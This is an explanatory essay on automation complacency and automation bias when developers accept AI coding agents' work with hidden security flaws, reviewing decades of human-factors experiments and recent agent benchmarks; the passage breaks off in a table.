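# Automation complacency when an AI agent's errors stay hidden

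## What complacency, automation bias and hidden errors are

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than the situation warrants, so that people notice its failures late or not at all. The classic case is a pilot supervising an autopilot. Psychologists have studied the problem for decades, mostly with laboratory tasks in which a failure showed on a display as soon as it happened. People now delegate whole jobs to AI agents, prominently in programming, where a coding agent plans, edits and tests code with little human input and hands back finished work. The code can run, pass its tests and still contain a security hole that nobody notices for months. It is unclear how much of the older research applies to errors that stay hidden like this. The errors discussed here are accidental, and deliberate sabotage by an agent is a separate problem.

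### A function that opens files

Suppose a company runs a website where customers download their invoices. A developer asks a coding agent for a function that opens the file at a given location, but never one outside the folder "/safedir". The agent writes the function and some tests, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. One test checks that the function opens "/safedir/invoice.pdf", and another checks that it refuses to open "/etc/passwd", where Unix systems list their user accounts. The developer skims the code, sees that the tests passed and accepts the function. Months later, someone discovers that it will open files all over the server.

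The small mistake is that the function checks only whether the location begins with "/safedir" before it opens the file. In most operating systems, two dots stand for the folder one level up. A request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd" begins with the right letters, so it passes the check, and the operating system then follows the dots out of "/safedir" and opens the account list. A symbolic link, which is an entry inside the folder that points to a file elsewhere, gets past the same check. The fix is to work out the real location (programmers call this canonicalizing the path) before comparing it with the permitted folder. Most programming languages have a ready-made function for finding the real location.

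Security specialists know this flaw well and call it path traversal. Its entry in MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses, *CWE-22*, includes almost the same code, except that the program deletes the file instead of opening it. The attacker's input in that example is "/safe_dir/../important.dat".

The task comes from an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), in which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, most of them students, to solve short programming problems, including this one. Some of them had an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One participant first got a function that opened any file, then added the instruction about "/safedir" and asked again. The assistant returned code that checked how the path began, and the participant accepted it. The assistant's answers often included this check but typically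 didn't canonicalize the path. Participants who solved the problem securely tended to know about canonicalizing already or to come across it while searching the web.

Codex is old for this field, and it was not an agent, so people copied its answers into their own code by hand. Current agents are far better at producing code that works, but their improvement on security is harder to see. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They told the agents only what the software should do, then graded the code with hidden tests for both function and security. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. On the tasks about paths and files, the six together did so on 24.3%.

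Every task had a known trap in it, so those percentages are not the odds that ordinary agent-written code is unsafe. Wu and colleagues also favored large fixes in large codebases when they took vulnerabilities from public records, because these are harder. Their instructions left out security, whereas the developer in the example named the folder. Still, a current agent can easily produce code that works and passes its tests but is unsafe.

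### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) identified three features that definitions of complacency share: a human monitors an automated system, the human monitors it less than some standard or optimum requires, and performance observably suffers, usually because the human misses a failure or reacts to it late.

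The developer clearly meets the first condition, since reviewing the agent's work was their job. The second is harder to judge because it depends on a standard that someone has to set. An operator who checks a very dependable gauge once an hour isn't complacent if it needs no more than that, even if it fails between checks. An engineer who knows how often a gauge fails and how much harm a failure does can at least try to calculate how often to check it, but nobody has a comparable figure for a forty-line function. The developer fell short if the standard is a company rule that a second person reads all code that touches the file system, but perhaps not if it is what most developers do on a busy afternoon.

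Hidden errors also make the third condition hard to check, because on the day of acceptance there is no effect on performance to observe. If the agent had happened to canonicalize the path, the same quick skim would have done no damage, and nobody would have had reason to mention it. So an outsider can identify complacency about hidden errors only long afterwards, or in an experiment where someone planted the error.

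Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which concerns how much a person checks. A person shows automation bias when they base a decision on an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the information themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

Researchers divide the mistakes that follow from automation bias into two kinds. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether language models defer too much to security scanners, explains that people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss problems that the aid did not flag. For example, a driver makes an omission error when he sees no blind-spot warning, changes lanes without looking and hits a cyclist. A driver makes a commission error when he follows the navigation system past a sign and the wrong way down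 a one-way street.

With a coding agent, errors of omission and commission tend to occur together. The tests gave no warning, so the developer didn't try any odd-looking paths, which was an error of omission. The agent also presented the function as finished, which amounts to advice to accept it, and following that advice was an error of commission. A single click on "accept" completed both. Unlike a blind-spot light, the agent produced both the code and most of the evidence that the code was good.

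### What "hidden" can mean

A hidden, or latent, error is a flaw in delivered work that is not apparent at acceptance and appears later or only under a specific test. A visible error is apparent immediately, for example through a crash or a failed test. Experimenters usually study hidden errors by planting silent defects, meaning code that is wrong but passes the supplied checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with 36 participants and a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions were correct, some were silently defective, and some failed the supplied checks and came with a comment that pointed to the problem.

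The word "hidden" can mean that an error gives no signal, that it is hard to find, or that it takes time to do harm or come to light. These three properties need not occur together.

Security flaws can give no signal when code is accepted because most tests confirm that a program does what it should, while security often depends on what it rejects. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that put fragmented network messages back together. All three passed the full public test suite, which checked for correct reassembly but never required a program to reject anything. Attacks on the three programs succeeded in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 attempts. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking whether any overlapped, although the notes given to the model included the rule about overlaps.

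More testing of the same sort doesn't help much. Wu and colleagues observed a related model, Kimi-K3, as it rebuilt the part of a program that imports uploaded archives. The model wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug triggered by corrupt archives, and went from 27 checks to 33. The resulting code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it read uploaded files with a parser that lets a file's contents determine what kinds of object the program creates. A developer who received this work would have seen a thorough test record and no sign of a problem.

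How hard a flaw is to find when someone looks for it is a separate matter. The hole in the file function is easy to find, because anyone who thinks to try a path containing two dots will see the problem within a minute. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study all passed the supplied checks, but participants fixed the one in a billing task 75% of the time and the one in another task only 8% of the time. The billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so one charge followed by an equal refund was enough to expose the defect. Difficulty also depends on who is looking, since a developer who has never heard of path traversal could study the file function for hours without seeing the problem.

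An error can also stay hidden because its harm is delayed. The term "latent" owes much to the psychologist James Reason, who wrote about disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, which do harm immediately, from latent failures, whose consequences can lie dormant until a local event triggers them. He was writing about the decisions of designers and managers, but the distinction applies well enough to bugs in code such as the faulty check, which does no harm on the server until someone types two dots.

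An error can cause harm long before anyone discovers it, or be discovered before it causes any. An attacker might read the company's files on the first night while the company finds out a year later, or a friendly tester might report the security hole before anyone has used it. If the worry is that people never learn from the errors they miss, the important date is when the developer hears about the error. The developer may never hear about it, or may have changed jobs or accepted several hundred more functions by then.

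A flaw can have one of these properties without another. If a team knowingly ships a bug that causes problems the following year, the consequences are delayed but the bug isn't hidden. Experiments with silent defects tend to involve hidden errors with little delay. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got no signal when an error occurred, but they saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. We can learn a good deal about missing signals from such an experiment, but rather little about how a delay of months affects people's habits.

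### Watching a process and accepting a product

The older research was mostly about people who watch a process as it runs. When a gauge drifts or an engine light comes on, the operator has to be looking at the time or soon after, so it matters how often they check the display. A flaw in finished code, by contrast, stays in the file, and the developer can look at it now or tomorrow, or send it to a colleague. The developer has to decide how much effort to put into checking the work before accepting it, and what to check, and may put in a lot of effort but still test the wrong thing.

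Dissanayake and colleagues describe the same change, from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work. In programming, it happened fast. Code-completion tools suggested code that the programmer inspected and then kept, changed or threw away. Agents take a goal, edit the files, run the tests and try again until the tests pass. The researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and heard that people watch little of this work. One interviewee would give the agent a prompt, do something else, and return to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

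A control-room supervisor who did that would be in trouble. With an agent, it is less obvious that anything has gone wrong, because a developer who watched every edit to the file function might still not have thought about the two dots. The boundary isn't sharp, though. When an agent stops for permission before each command, its user approves steps as they come, somewhat like a control-room operator.

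This difference affects how far we can apply the laboratory finding that people who supervise reliable automation miss more of its failures. Reliability there means the share of cases the automation handles correctly, which depends heavily on what counts as correct. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5 handled about nine tasks in ten correctly if the code only had to work, and one in four if it also had to be secure. A developer who judges the code by whether it passes its tests sees a success rate close to the first figure. Consistency is whether reliability stays constant over time. It matters because supervisors have more reason to keep checking an erratic system.

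The usual measure of a supervisor's performance is the detection rate, the share of failures or flaws that the person notices. Outside the laboratory, this rate is very hard to measure for hidden errors because nobody knows the total number of flaws. In some experiments, called single-failure studies, the automation fails only once in a session. These studies more closely resemble real work with a very reliable system, but they provide only one observation per person.

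### The question and three answers to it

There are three views on whether people who delegate to an AI agent check its work too little when its errors stay hidden, and why. The first is that hidden errors make complacency worse, because each flawed function the developer accepts seems like another success and nothing corrects that impression in time. The second is that checking less is often sensible, because a careful review takes time and many reviews would turn up nothing. The third is that the developer lacks knowledge rather than attention, and would have missed the security hole even after reading every line twice because they didn't know what two dots do in a file path.

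## What experiments found when people supervise imperfect automation

The belief that people grow complacent about reliable automation comes more from one experiment than from any other. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions and counted how many of the automation's failures they noticed. Most participants had three jobs at once. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window and switching fuel pumps on and off to keep two tanks at the right level. The third was to back up a computer that looked after four engine gauges but sometimes failed.

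### The gauges and the green light

A year earlier, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had described the main experiment, which had 24 participants. The pointer on each gauge wobbled around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers began to wobble around a different point, representing an engine malfunction. When the computer caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. When the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the stray pointer and press the right key.

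"Reliability" here meant the share of malfunctions that the computer caught. At the high setting it caught 14 of 16 (87.5%), leaving two for the human in each ten-minute block. At the low setting it caught 9 of 16 (56.25%), leaving seven. (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower figure as 52%, which doesn't match the counts in the original report.) The computer stayed at one setting throughout for half of the participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the other half.

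People with the alternating computer caught 82% of its failures, and people with the steady computer caught 33%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they differed clearly after about 20. The researchers switched off the gauge automation for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the steady computer then did better than before, but they still missed more failures than the others. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, whether the computer was steady or not.

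Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues put the detection rate for manual monitoring, with no computer, at 75% in a chapter of *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, ed., 1993). So people were less than half as good at spotting a stray pointer when they backed up a steady computer as when they did the job themselves.

The steady computer caught many of the malfunctions on its own, so this doesn't mean that it did harm. The table combines what the computer caught with what people caught, on the assumption that people caught about a third of the failures at either steady setting.

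| Who watched the gauges | Computer caught | Person caught, of the rest | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | none | 75% | 75% |
| Person and steady computer, high setting | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Person and steady computer, low setting | 56% | 33% | 71% |
| Person and alternating computer | 72% on average | 82% | 95% |

An inattentive person paired with the better steady computer easily outperformed a careful person working alone, but a person paired with the worse one did slightly worse than the person alone. The pair with the alternating computer did best of all, even though that computer was on average much less reliable than the better steady one.

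### What people learned about their misses

The researchers did not tell participants about the failures they missed. When a participant pressed the right key, the pointer returned to the center and stayed there for a second and a half. Otherwise, the fault corrected itself ten seconds after it began, and the green light stayed on the whole time. The researchers told participants how they had performed at the end of training, but participants had done everything by hand during training. A person who missed both failures in a ten-minute block therefore had much the same experience as a person whose computer had caught every fault.

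That makes this experiment more similar to the case of hidden errors than it looks. The failures did appear on a display immediately, as people usually say about the older research, but they disappeared after ten seconds and had no consequences. Someone who missed one was roughly like the developer who accepted the faulty file function and had no reason to think anything was wrong. The check was easier in the experiment, though, because a glance at the right moment was enough to catch a stray pointer.

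Neither group was told about its misses, so the lack of feedback can't explain the gap between them. But people with the alternating computer regularly had a ten-minute stretch with seven failures. They caught many of those, and each catch reminded them that the computer could fail. People with the steady computer missed 67% of failures. We can't say how much of that was due to their not knowing about earlier misses, because the researchers didn't test what happens when a buzzer sounds after every miss.

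Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would take care of the gauges. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges was therefore following the first instruction but neglecting the second. Nobody had worked out how often a sensible person would have looked, which later researchers tried to address by comparing people with an optimal standard.

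### Consistency and reliability

The 33% and 82% figures compare automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. They are evidence about the effect of consistency and don't show that people miss more failures when automation is more reliable.

People with the alternating computer faced two failures in one block and seven in the next, while people with steady computers faced either two or seven in every block. Both groups averaged 4.5 failures per block, so the alternating group didn't do better just because it saw more failures. The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form an attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that the attitude becomes fixed if the device keeps behaving in the same way. On this account, people with a steady computer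 formed an opinion of it early and stopped revising it.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested the effect of reliability itself by comparing the two steady settings, and found no significant difference. They called this somewhat surprising, but a sizable effect could easily go undetected in an experiment this small. The 24 participants were split into four groups, which left about six on each side of the comparison, and those at the high setting had only two failures per block to catch or miss.

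Later experiments did find that the level of reliability affects how well people detect failures. May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people detected fewer failures as reliability rose. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the original experiment in 2004 and found worse detection when reliability was constantly high than when it was constantly low. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 participants, none of them pilots, at three levels of reliability, and again found the most complacency when reliability was high and constant. Their participants also felt that the work had become less demanding by the end, so overload did not explain the missed failures. Most likely, the effect is real and the original 1993 experiment was too small to show it.

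In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 data points from 20 studies of aids that diagnose or warn of a problem. They estimated that people with such an aid do no better than people without one when its reliability is 70%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. Below that level, the aid tends to make performance worse. The 70% figure is widely quoted, and people sometimes mistake it for the point at which complacency begins. Reliability in this analysis meant how often the aid's diagnosis was right, so both false alarms and misses counted against it.

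A margin of that size runs from 56% to 84%, which is too wide to guide a decision about whether to use a particular aid. The 1993 figures show why a single threshold can't predict whether an aid will help. With the steady computer, at 56%, the pair did slightly worse than a person alone, as the threshold would suggest. The alternating computer averaged 72%, right at the threshold, yet the pair beat a person alone by 20 points.

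### Sessions with a single failure

Even the better computer in the 1993 experiment failed every five minutes, which is more often than real autopilots do. Parasuraman and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested that complacency might still matter at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, which they hadn't tested. Researchers have tried to get closer to that range with single-failure studies.

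Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used the same kind of flight simulation with three groups. One group steered, managed fuel and supervised the engine automation. Another only supervised the engine automation, and the third did a simple vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal. People with all three jobs were worse at catching the one automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand. They were also more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only supervised the engine automation caught it equally well early and late.

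The third group, which did the plain vigilance task, also did worse late in the session, even though it had no automation to trust. Psychologists have long known that people get worse at detecting rare signals as time passes, so the decline over half an hour isn't good evidence of complacency by itself. The comparison with manual monitoring is better evidence.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. The automation failed once in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and participants monitored the system less well as they gained experience with it. They also did worse on displays that took more thought to read. As reliability rose, trust increased and monitoring got worse. This fits the idea that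 trust causes poor monitoring but doesn't prove it, because reliability could have affected the two separately.

A stray pointer on a gauge is about the easiest failure to notice, and people missed most of those when they were busy. Code takes much more thought to read than any gauge, so if Bailey and Scerbo's finding about complex displays carries over, the figures from simple gauges could be too optimistic for code review.

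De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, put people in a simulated car that controlled its own speed and distance from other traffic. When another car merged in front and the automation didn't respond, about half of the drivers failed to take over. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it missed a particular conflict, fewer of them caught that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

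All of these studies are imprecise because each person contributes only one observation. If 10 people out of 20 miss a failure, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. The results may also depend on peculiarities of the single event tested. Perhaps the merging car was unusually hard to see coming, or drivers assumed it would speed up.

### The first failure and a null result

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found mixed evidence for the first-failure effect, in which people who have never seen a system fail handle its first failure especially badly and then improve. If the effect were consistent, one failure would be enough to correct people's complacency. Some experimenters saw a large drop in performance at the first failure and a recovery afterward, while others saw no difference between the first failure and later ones.

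The effect is hard to test because each person has only one first failure, and by the second they are also more practiced and more tired. Recovery also depends on the person noticing the failure. In the 1993 experiment, people using a computer whose reliability stayed constant went through 20 or 70 failures before the final shutdown and didn't notice most of them. Their detection rate stayed low. That is what one would expect if people learn only from failures they notice, although the experimenters didn't set out to test this.

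One early study, *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task with and without Computer Aiding* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), found no complacency. Participants watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, some with an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, and the people using it caught the conflicts it missed about as well as people working without it.

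Thackray and Touchstone may have found no effect because their participants had only the radar screen to watch. In the 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues' participants also performed well when they had only the gauges to watch. If this explanation is right, the null result fits the rest of the evidence, and complacency arises only when other tasks compete for attention. But each person saw only two failures, so the evidence for no effect is weak, and Molloy and Parasuraman found that people with only a simple display to watch got worse within half an hour.

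A developer who delegates to a coding agent usually has something else to do, since that is much of the point of delegating. But they can put off the review until they have time for it, which the controllers and the people at the flight simulator couldn't do.

### Looking without noticing

The simplest explanation for a missed failure is that the person was looking somewhere else, and some eye-tracking evidence supports this. Metzger and Parasuraman found that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

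*Automation-Related Monitoring Inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) moved the engine gauges to the middle of the screen, where people were already looking, but people still monitored the automated gauges poorly. Apparently, having a gauge in front of them isn't enough to make people take in what it shows.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which participants could have discovered by calling up the right readings. Some of those who accepted it hadn't called up enough readings, but others had called up every reading they needed and accepted it anyway.

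This makes it hard to measure checking by counting glances, clicks or minutes. A developer may open every file that an agent changed, scroll to the bottom of each and take in very little. It is also hard to tell whether someone missed an error through inattention or lack of knowledge. Manzey and colleagues had trained their participants to read the displays, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation there. In code review, someone who read the faulty check and approved it may have stopped thinking or may never have known what was wrong with it.

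In another flight simulator experiment in the volume that Morrison edited, the researchers had some participants monitor the gauges manually for ten minutes midway through the sessions. In the next automated block, those participants caught about 60% of the failures, compared with roughly 30% for those who had no such break. The advantage then shrank over the remaining blocks. Ten minutes is unlikely to have taught anyone a new skill, so the participants evidently already had the ability to catch more failures but had not been using it.

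### Following the aid

Research on automation bias developed alongside these monitoring experiments, mostly using aids that give warnings or advice. Experimenters usually keep correct information visible, so participants who check it can find out that the aid is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges that the researchers described as completely reliable, and some also had an aid that monitored the system and recommended actions. At a few points the aid failed to report an event that needed a response. People with the aid responded to 59% of those events, while people without one responded to 97%. At other points the aid recommended the wrong action, and people followed it about two thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

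The 97% figure shows that the events were easy, so the errors of omission can't have come from a lack of skill. The only thing that had changed was the presence of a usually dependable aid.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The automation made several mistakes, such as loading the wrong altitude, and gave no warning. Pilots missed these mistakes about 55% of the time. Making some of the pilots more accountable made no significant difference. At one point, a message indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, although they said that such a message wouldn't be enough on its own. About two thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none.

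The pilots' mistaken reports are a reason to be cautious about studying developers with questionnaires. The pilots may have been sincere, because they knew what a proper check involved and seem to have remembered the results of one they hadn't made. A developer who says they always look over the agent's changes to the file system may likewise sincerely remember checks that they didn't make.

The most useful automation-bias study for hidden errors comes from medicine. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms before a specialist decides whether to call the patient back. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed the same 60 cases to 20 specialists who could see the software's marks and 19 who couldn't. For cancers the software had left unmarked, the specialists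 who couldn't see the marks made the right decision 46% of the time, compared with 21% for those who could.

The mammogram experiment is the closest of the older experiments to a developer reviewing an agent's work. A mammogram, like a file of code, is already finished when the specialist reviews it, and nothing signals a missed cancer when the specialist moves on to the next case. The absence of a mark from the aid is rather like a passing test, because it suggests that nothing is wrong without proving it. When the aid left cancers unmarked, its users' detections fell by more than half.

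The study also shows that inattention is only part of the problem. Specialists working without the software still missed 54% of these cancers, compared with 79% for those who had it. If the two groups were equally good, about two thirds of the misses in the group with software would have happened anyway, because the cancers were hard to see. The exact proportions wouldn't hold in a clinic, since each group had only about 20 specialists and Alberdi and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which the software did badly on half of the cancers. But one would expect the same mixture of hard cases and misplaced reassurance in code review, and a raw count of missed flaws wouldn't separate the two.

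### Professionals in realistic settings

Pilots, controllers and mammogram specialists all made these mistakes, so inexperience alone doesn't explain them. Researchers have also disputed for more than a decade whether the laboratory results apply to a whole workplace, with its procedures, colleagues and years of training.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, pooled 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. A machine that highlights relevant information has a low degree of automation, and one that decides what to do and does it has a high degree. Higher degrees went with better performance and a lighter workload as long as the automation worked. They also went with worse performance when it failed, and with poorer situation awareness, which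 is a person's grasp of what the system is currently doing. Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger the trees are, the harder they fall.

Programming has moved up this scale, from tools that suggest a line of code to agents that deliver a finished change. If the lumberjack effect holds for programming, developers should handle an agent's mistakes worse than they handled bad suggestions. But the meta-analysis covers only the effect of how much the machine does, not the effect of making it more reliable at the same work.

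Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different degrees of automated support. Higher degrees of automation did not harm performance when something failed, and situation awareness improved, the opposite of the prediction. They advised designers to be careful about extending results from simple work to complex work. They had argued earlier, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that the existing data might not suit decisions about complex workplaces.

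Several people behind the meta-analysis replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) that a plant valve had failed in the simulator, while the automated support, which guided operators through test procedures, kept working. A good support system should help people deal with a broken valve, so it is no surprise that more support did no harm. In a proper test, the support system would have suggested a wrong step or failed to mention a critical condition.

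They had other complaints. The study didn't measure performance under normal conditions, so it couldn't show a trade-off. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. And as the degree of automation rose, the operators reported more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

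The objection about the valve seems decisive to me for the question of hidden errors. The equivalent in programming would be to give developers a bug that was already in the company's software, lend them an agent that works well, and conclude that agents don't make people miss mistakes. Still, a flawed test of the lumberjack effect in a real workplace isn't evidence for the effect. Wickens and colleagues conceded that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback of the 18 studies, and they called it an open issue whether the effect applies in such settings. They noted that accident reports often point to the same causes. But those reports leave out the flights on which a pilot caught the problem.

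### How firm the findings are

The best-supported finding is that people who are busy with other work miss automation failures that they would have caught if they had been doing the task themselves. Studies have found this effect with gauges, aircraft conflicts and mammograms, among both students and professionals, and researchers with no stake in the original experiment have found it too. It appears even when the automation fails only once. The size of the effect in any given job is much less certain. The 33% figure comes from a particular arrangement of three tasks on a screen, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

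There is decent evidence that people check automation less well when it is more reliable. Bailey and Scerbo, Bagheri and Jamieson, and Singh and colleagues all found this effect, with different numbers of failures and different participants. Nobody has measured the relationship well enough for a manager to predict how much worse people check at 99% reliability than at 90%.

The evidence for the consistency effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Although the effect is very large, the famous comparison comes from 24 people in one laboratory. It also used a computer whose reliability changed sharply, from missing one malfunction in eight to missing nearly half. A coding agent that is slightly worse at some tasks than at others varies much less, and its user can't count on the worse periods coming every ten minutes.

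A few people did a large share of this work. Parasuraman co-wrote the 1993 experiment, the first single-failure study, the study of air traffic controllers and the 2010 review that most people cite for all of them. Molloy and Singh co-wrote several of the follow-ups. This is normal in a small field and no reason to distrust the results, but it means there are fewer independent confirmations than papers.

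The early experimenters varied how often the automation failed, how regularly it failed, and what else people had to do. But none of the experiments described here compared two groups that had the same automation and the same failures and differed only in whether they were told about each miss. This is the largest gap in the evidence on hidden errors, and the early experimenters could easily have filled it.

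## The view that hidden errors make complacency worse

No experiment has isolated the effect of never learning which errors one missed, so the case for this view starts from a theory of how complacency grows, the integrated model of complacency and automation bias in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. They developed it to explain why busy people overlook abnormal gauge readings and follow wrong advice, not why they miss security holes in finished code. But in their model, people become more careful mainly by experiencing failures, which they can't do when errors stay hidden.

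### How the integrated model works

The model begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to pay less attention when working with a particular automated system. This tendency depends on how much of the work the system does, how reliable and consistent the system is, how readily the person trusts machines, and what the task is.

A high potential for complacency does no harm by itself. A developer with a free afternoon may read every line an agent writes, even if they trust it completely. But when several jobs compete for attention, people tend to give less of it to the one that the automation seems to be handling. They may stop looking up the raw information, or keep looking it up without taking it in.

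When people monitor automation less closely, usually nothing bad happens, because the automation was right, and they have saved some effort. Parasuraman and Manzey likened what happens next to "learned carelessness", in which people who get away with a shortcut come to treat it as safe. Their complacency potential rises, they monitor a little less closely next time, and they get away with that too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) pointed out in *Misuse of automation* that this is more likely the more reliably the aid works.

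A second feedback loop pushes the other way. When the automation fails and the person notices, they trust it less and check it more.

AI users describe both loops. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who examined the system's work at first, then decided that it was doing a good job and could be left alone. Another found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The interviewers had asked for occasions when people accepted output without careful evaluation, so these stories illustrate the loops but don't show how common they are.

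### Where a hidden error enters

Parasuraman and Manzey didn't test the next step, which is an inference from the model. Both loops depend on what the person experiences. When the developer accepts the faulty file function after a two-minute skim, the tests have passed and the feature ships, just as if the function had been correct. The hidden error therefore reinforces the first loop as a real success would, and it doesn't trigger the corrective loop.

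Unlike hidden errors, visible errors counter complacency without anyone planning it. A developer whose agent delivers a crashing program every few days is regularly reminded that the agent makes mistakes.

Agents also fix some kinds of error more readily than others. An agent that reruns its tests until they pass will fix many mistakes that its user would otherwise have noticed. But the tests give it no reason to fix mistakes they don't cover. So as agents get better at testing their own work, a growing share of the remaining errors will probably be hidden.

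### A hundred tasks

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives an agent 100 tasks. It visibly fails four and returns four others with hidden flaws. The company then upgrades to a better agent, which visibly fails only one task but still returns four with hidden flaws.

| Out of 100 tasks | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden flaws | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability the developer sees | 96% | 99% |
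| True reliability | 92% | 95% |
| Hidden flaws as a share of all errors | one half | four fifths |
| Chance that work which looks fine is flawed | 4 in 96 (4.2%) | 4 in 99 (4.0%) |

The developer is right that the agent has improved. But the last row has hardly changed, so they have almost as much reason as before to check work that looks fine. They now see fewer failures to remind them to check. At ten tasks a day, they used to see a failure every two or three days, and now they see one about every two working weeks.

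Suppose the developer used to catch half of the hidden flaws, so that flaws got through in two of every 100 tasks. If the developer relaxes because of the long stretches without visible errors and catches only a quarter, flaws get through in three. The company then has more security holes than before, even though it bought a better agent.

That result depends heavily on assuming that hidden flaws stayed at four. If the upgrade had cut them to one as well, the developer could stop checking altogether and still let fewer flaws through than before. The argument holds only if hidden flaws decline more slowly than visible ones, by enough to outweigh the loss of checking. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, in which the best agent's code usually worked but was rarely also secure, fits that assumption. But it compares agents at one point in time, so it can't show how fast either kind of flaw is declining.

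The gap between an agent's apparent and true reliability can also be far larger than in the example. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 real bugs from Python projects and ran each model five times on each bug. GPT-5 returned a patch every time, but only 44% of its runs fixed the bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned a patch on 70% of runs and fixed the bug on 50%. Someone who judged the two models only by whether they returned a patch would have preferred GPT-5, even though it fixed the bug less often. In 100 runs, Gemini's user would have had about 30 visible failures and about 20 wrong patches, while GPT-5's user would have had no visible failures and 56 wrong patches.

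Rerunning GPT-5 would often have given false reassurance. On 19 of the 50 bugs, it returned a wrong patch on all five runs, and its wrong patches for a given bug tended to be similar. Mehta describes the danger as mistaking reliability for competence.

These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date. Mehta also counted a patch as wrong when it failed the project's full test suite, so a user with those tests could have seen the failure. Mehta replies that people who use agents at work rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix and tend to check whether the agent finished instead. That seems fair for many bug fixes, but a team with good tests would see much less of this problem.

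### Which laboratory conditions recur

Parasuraman and Manzey based their model on research on monitoring and decision aids, and some conditions in that research are missing when people delegate to an agent.

| Condition in the laboratory | Does it recur in delegated work? |
|---|---|
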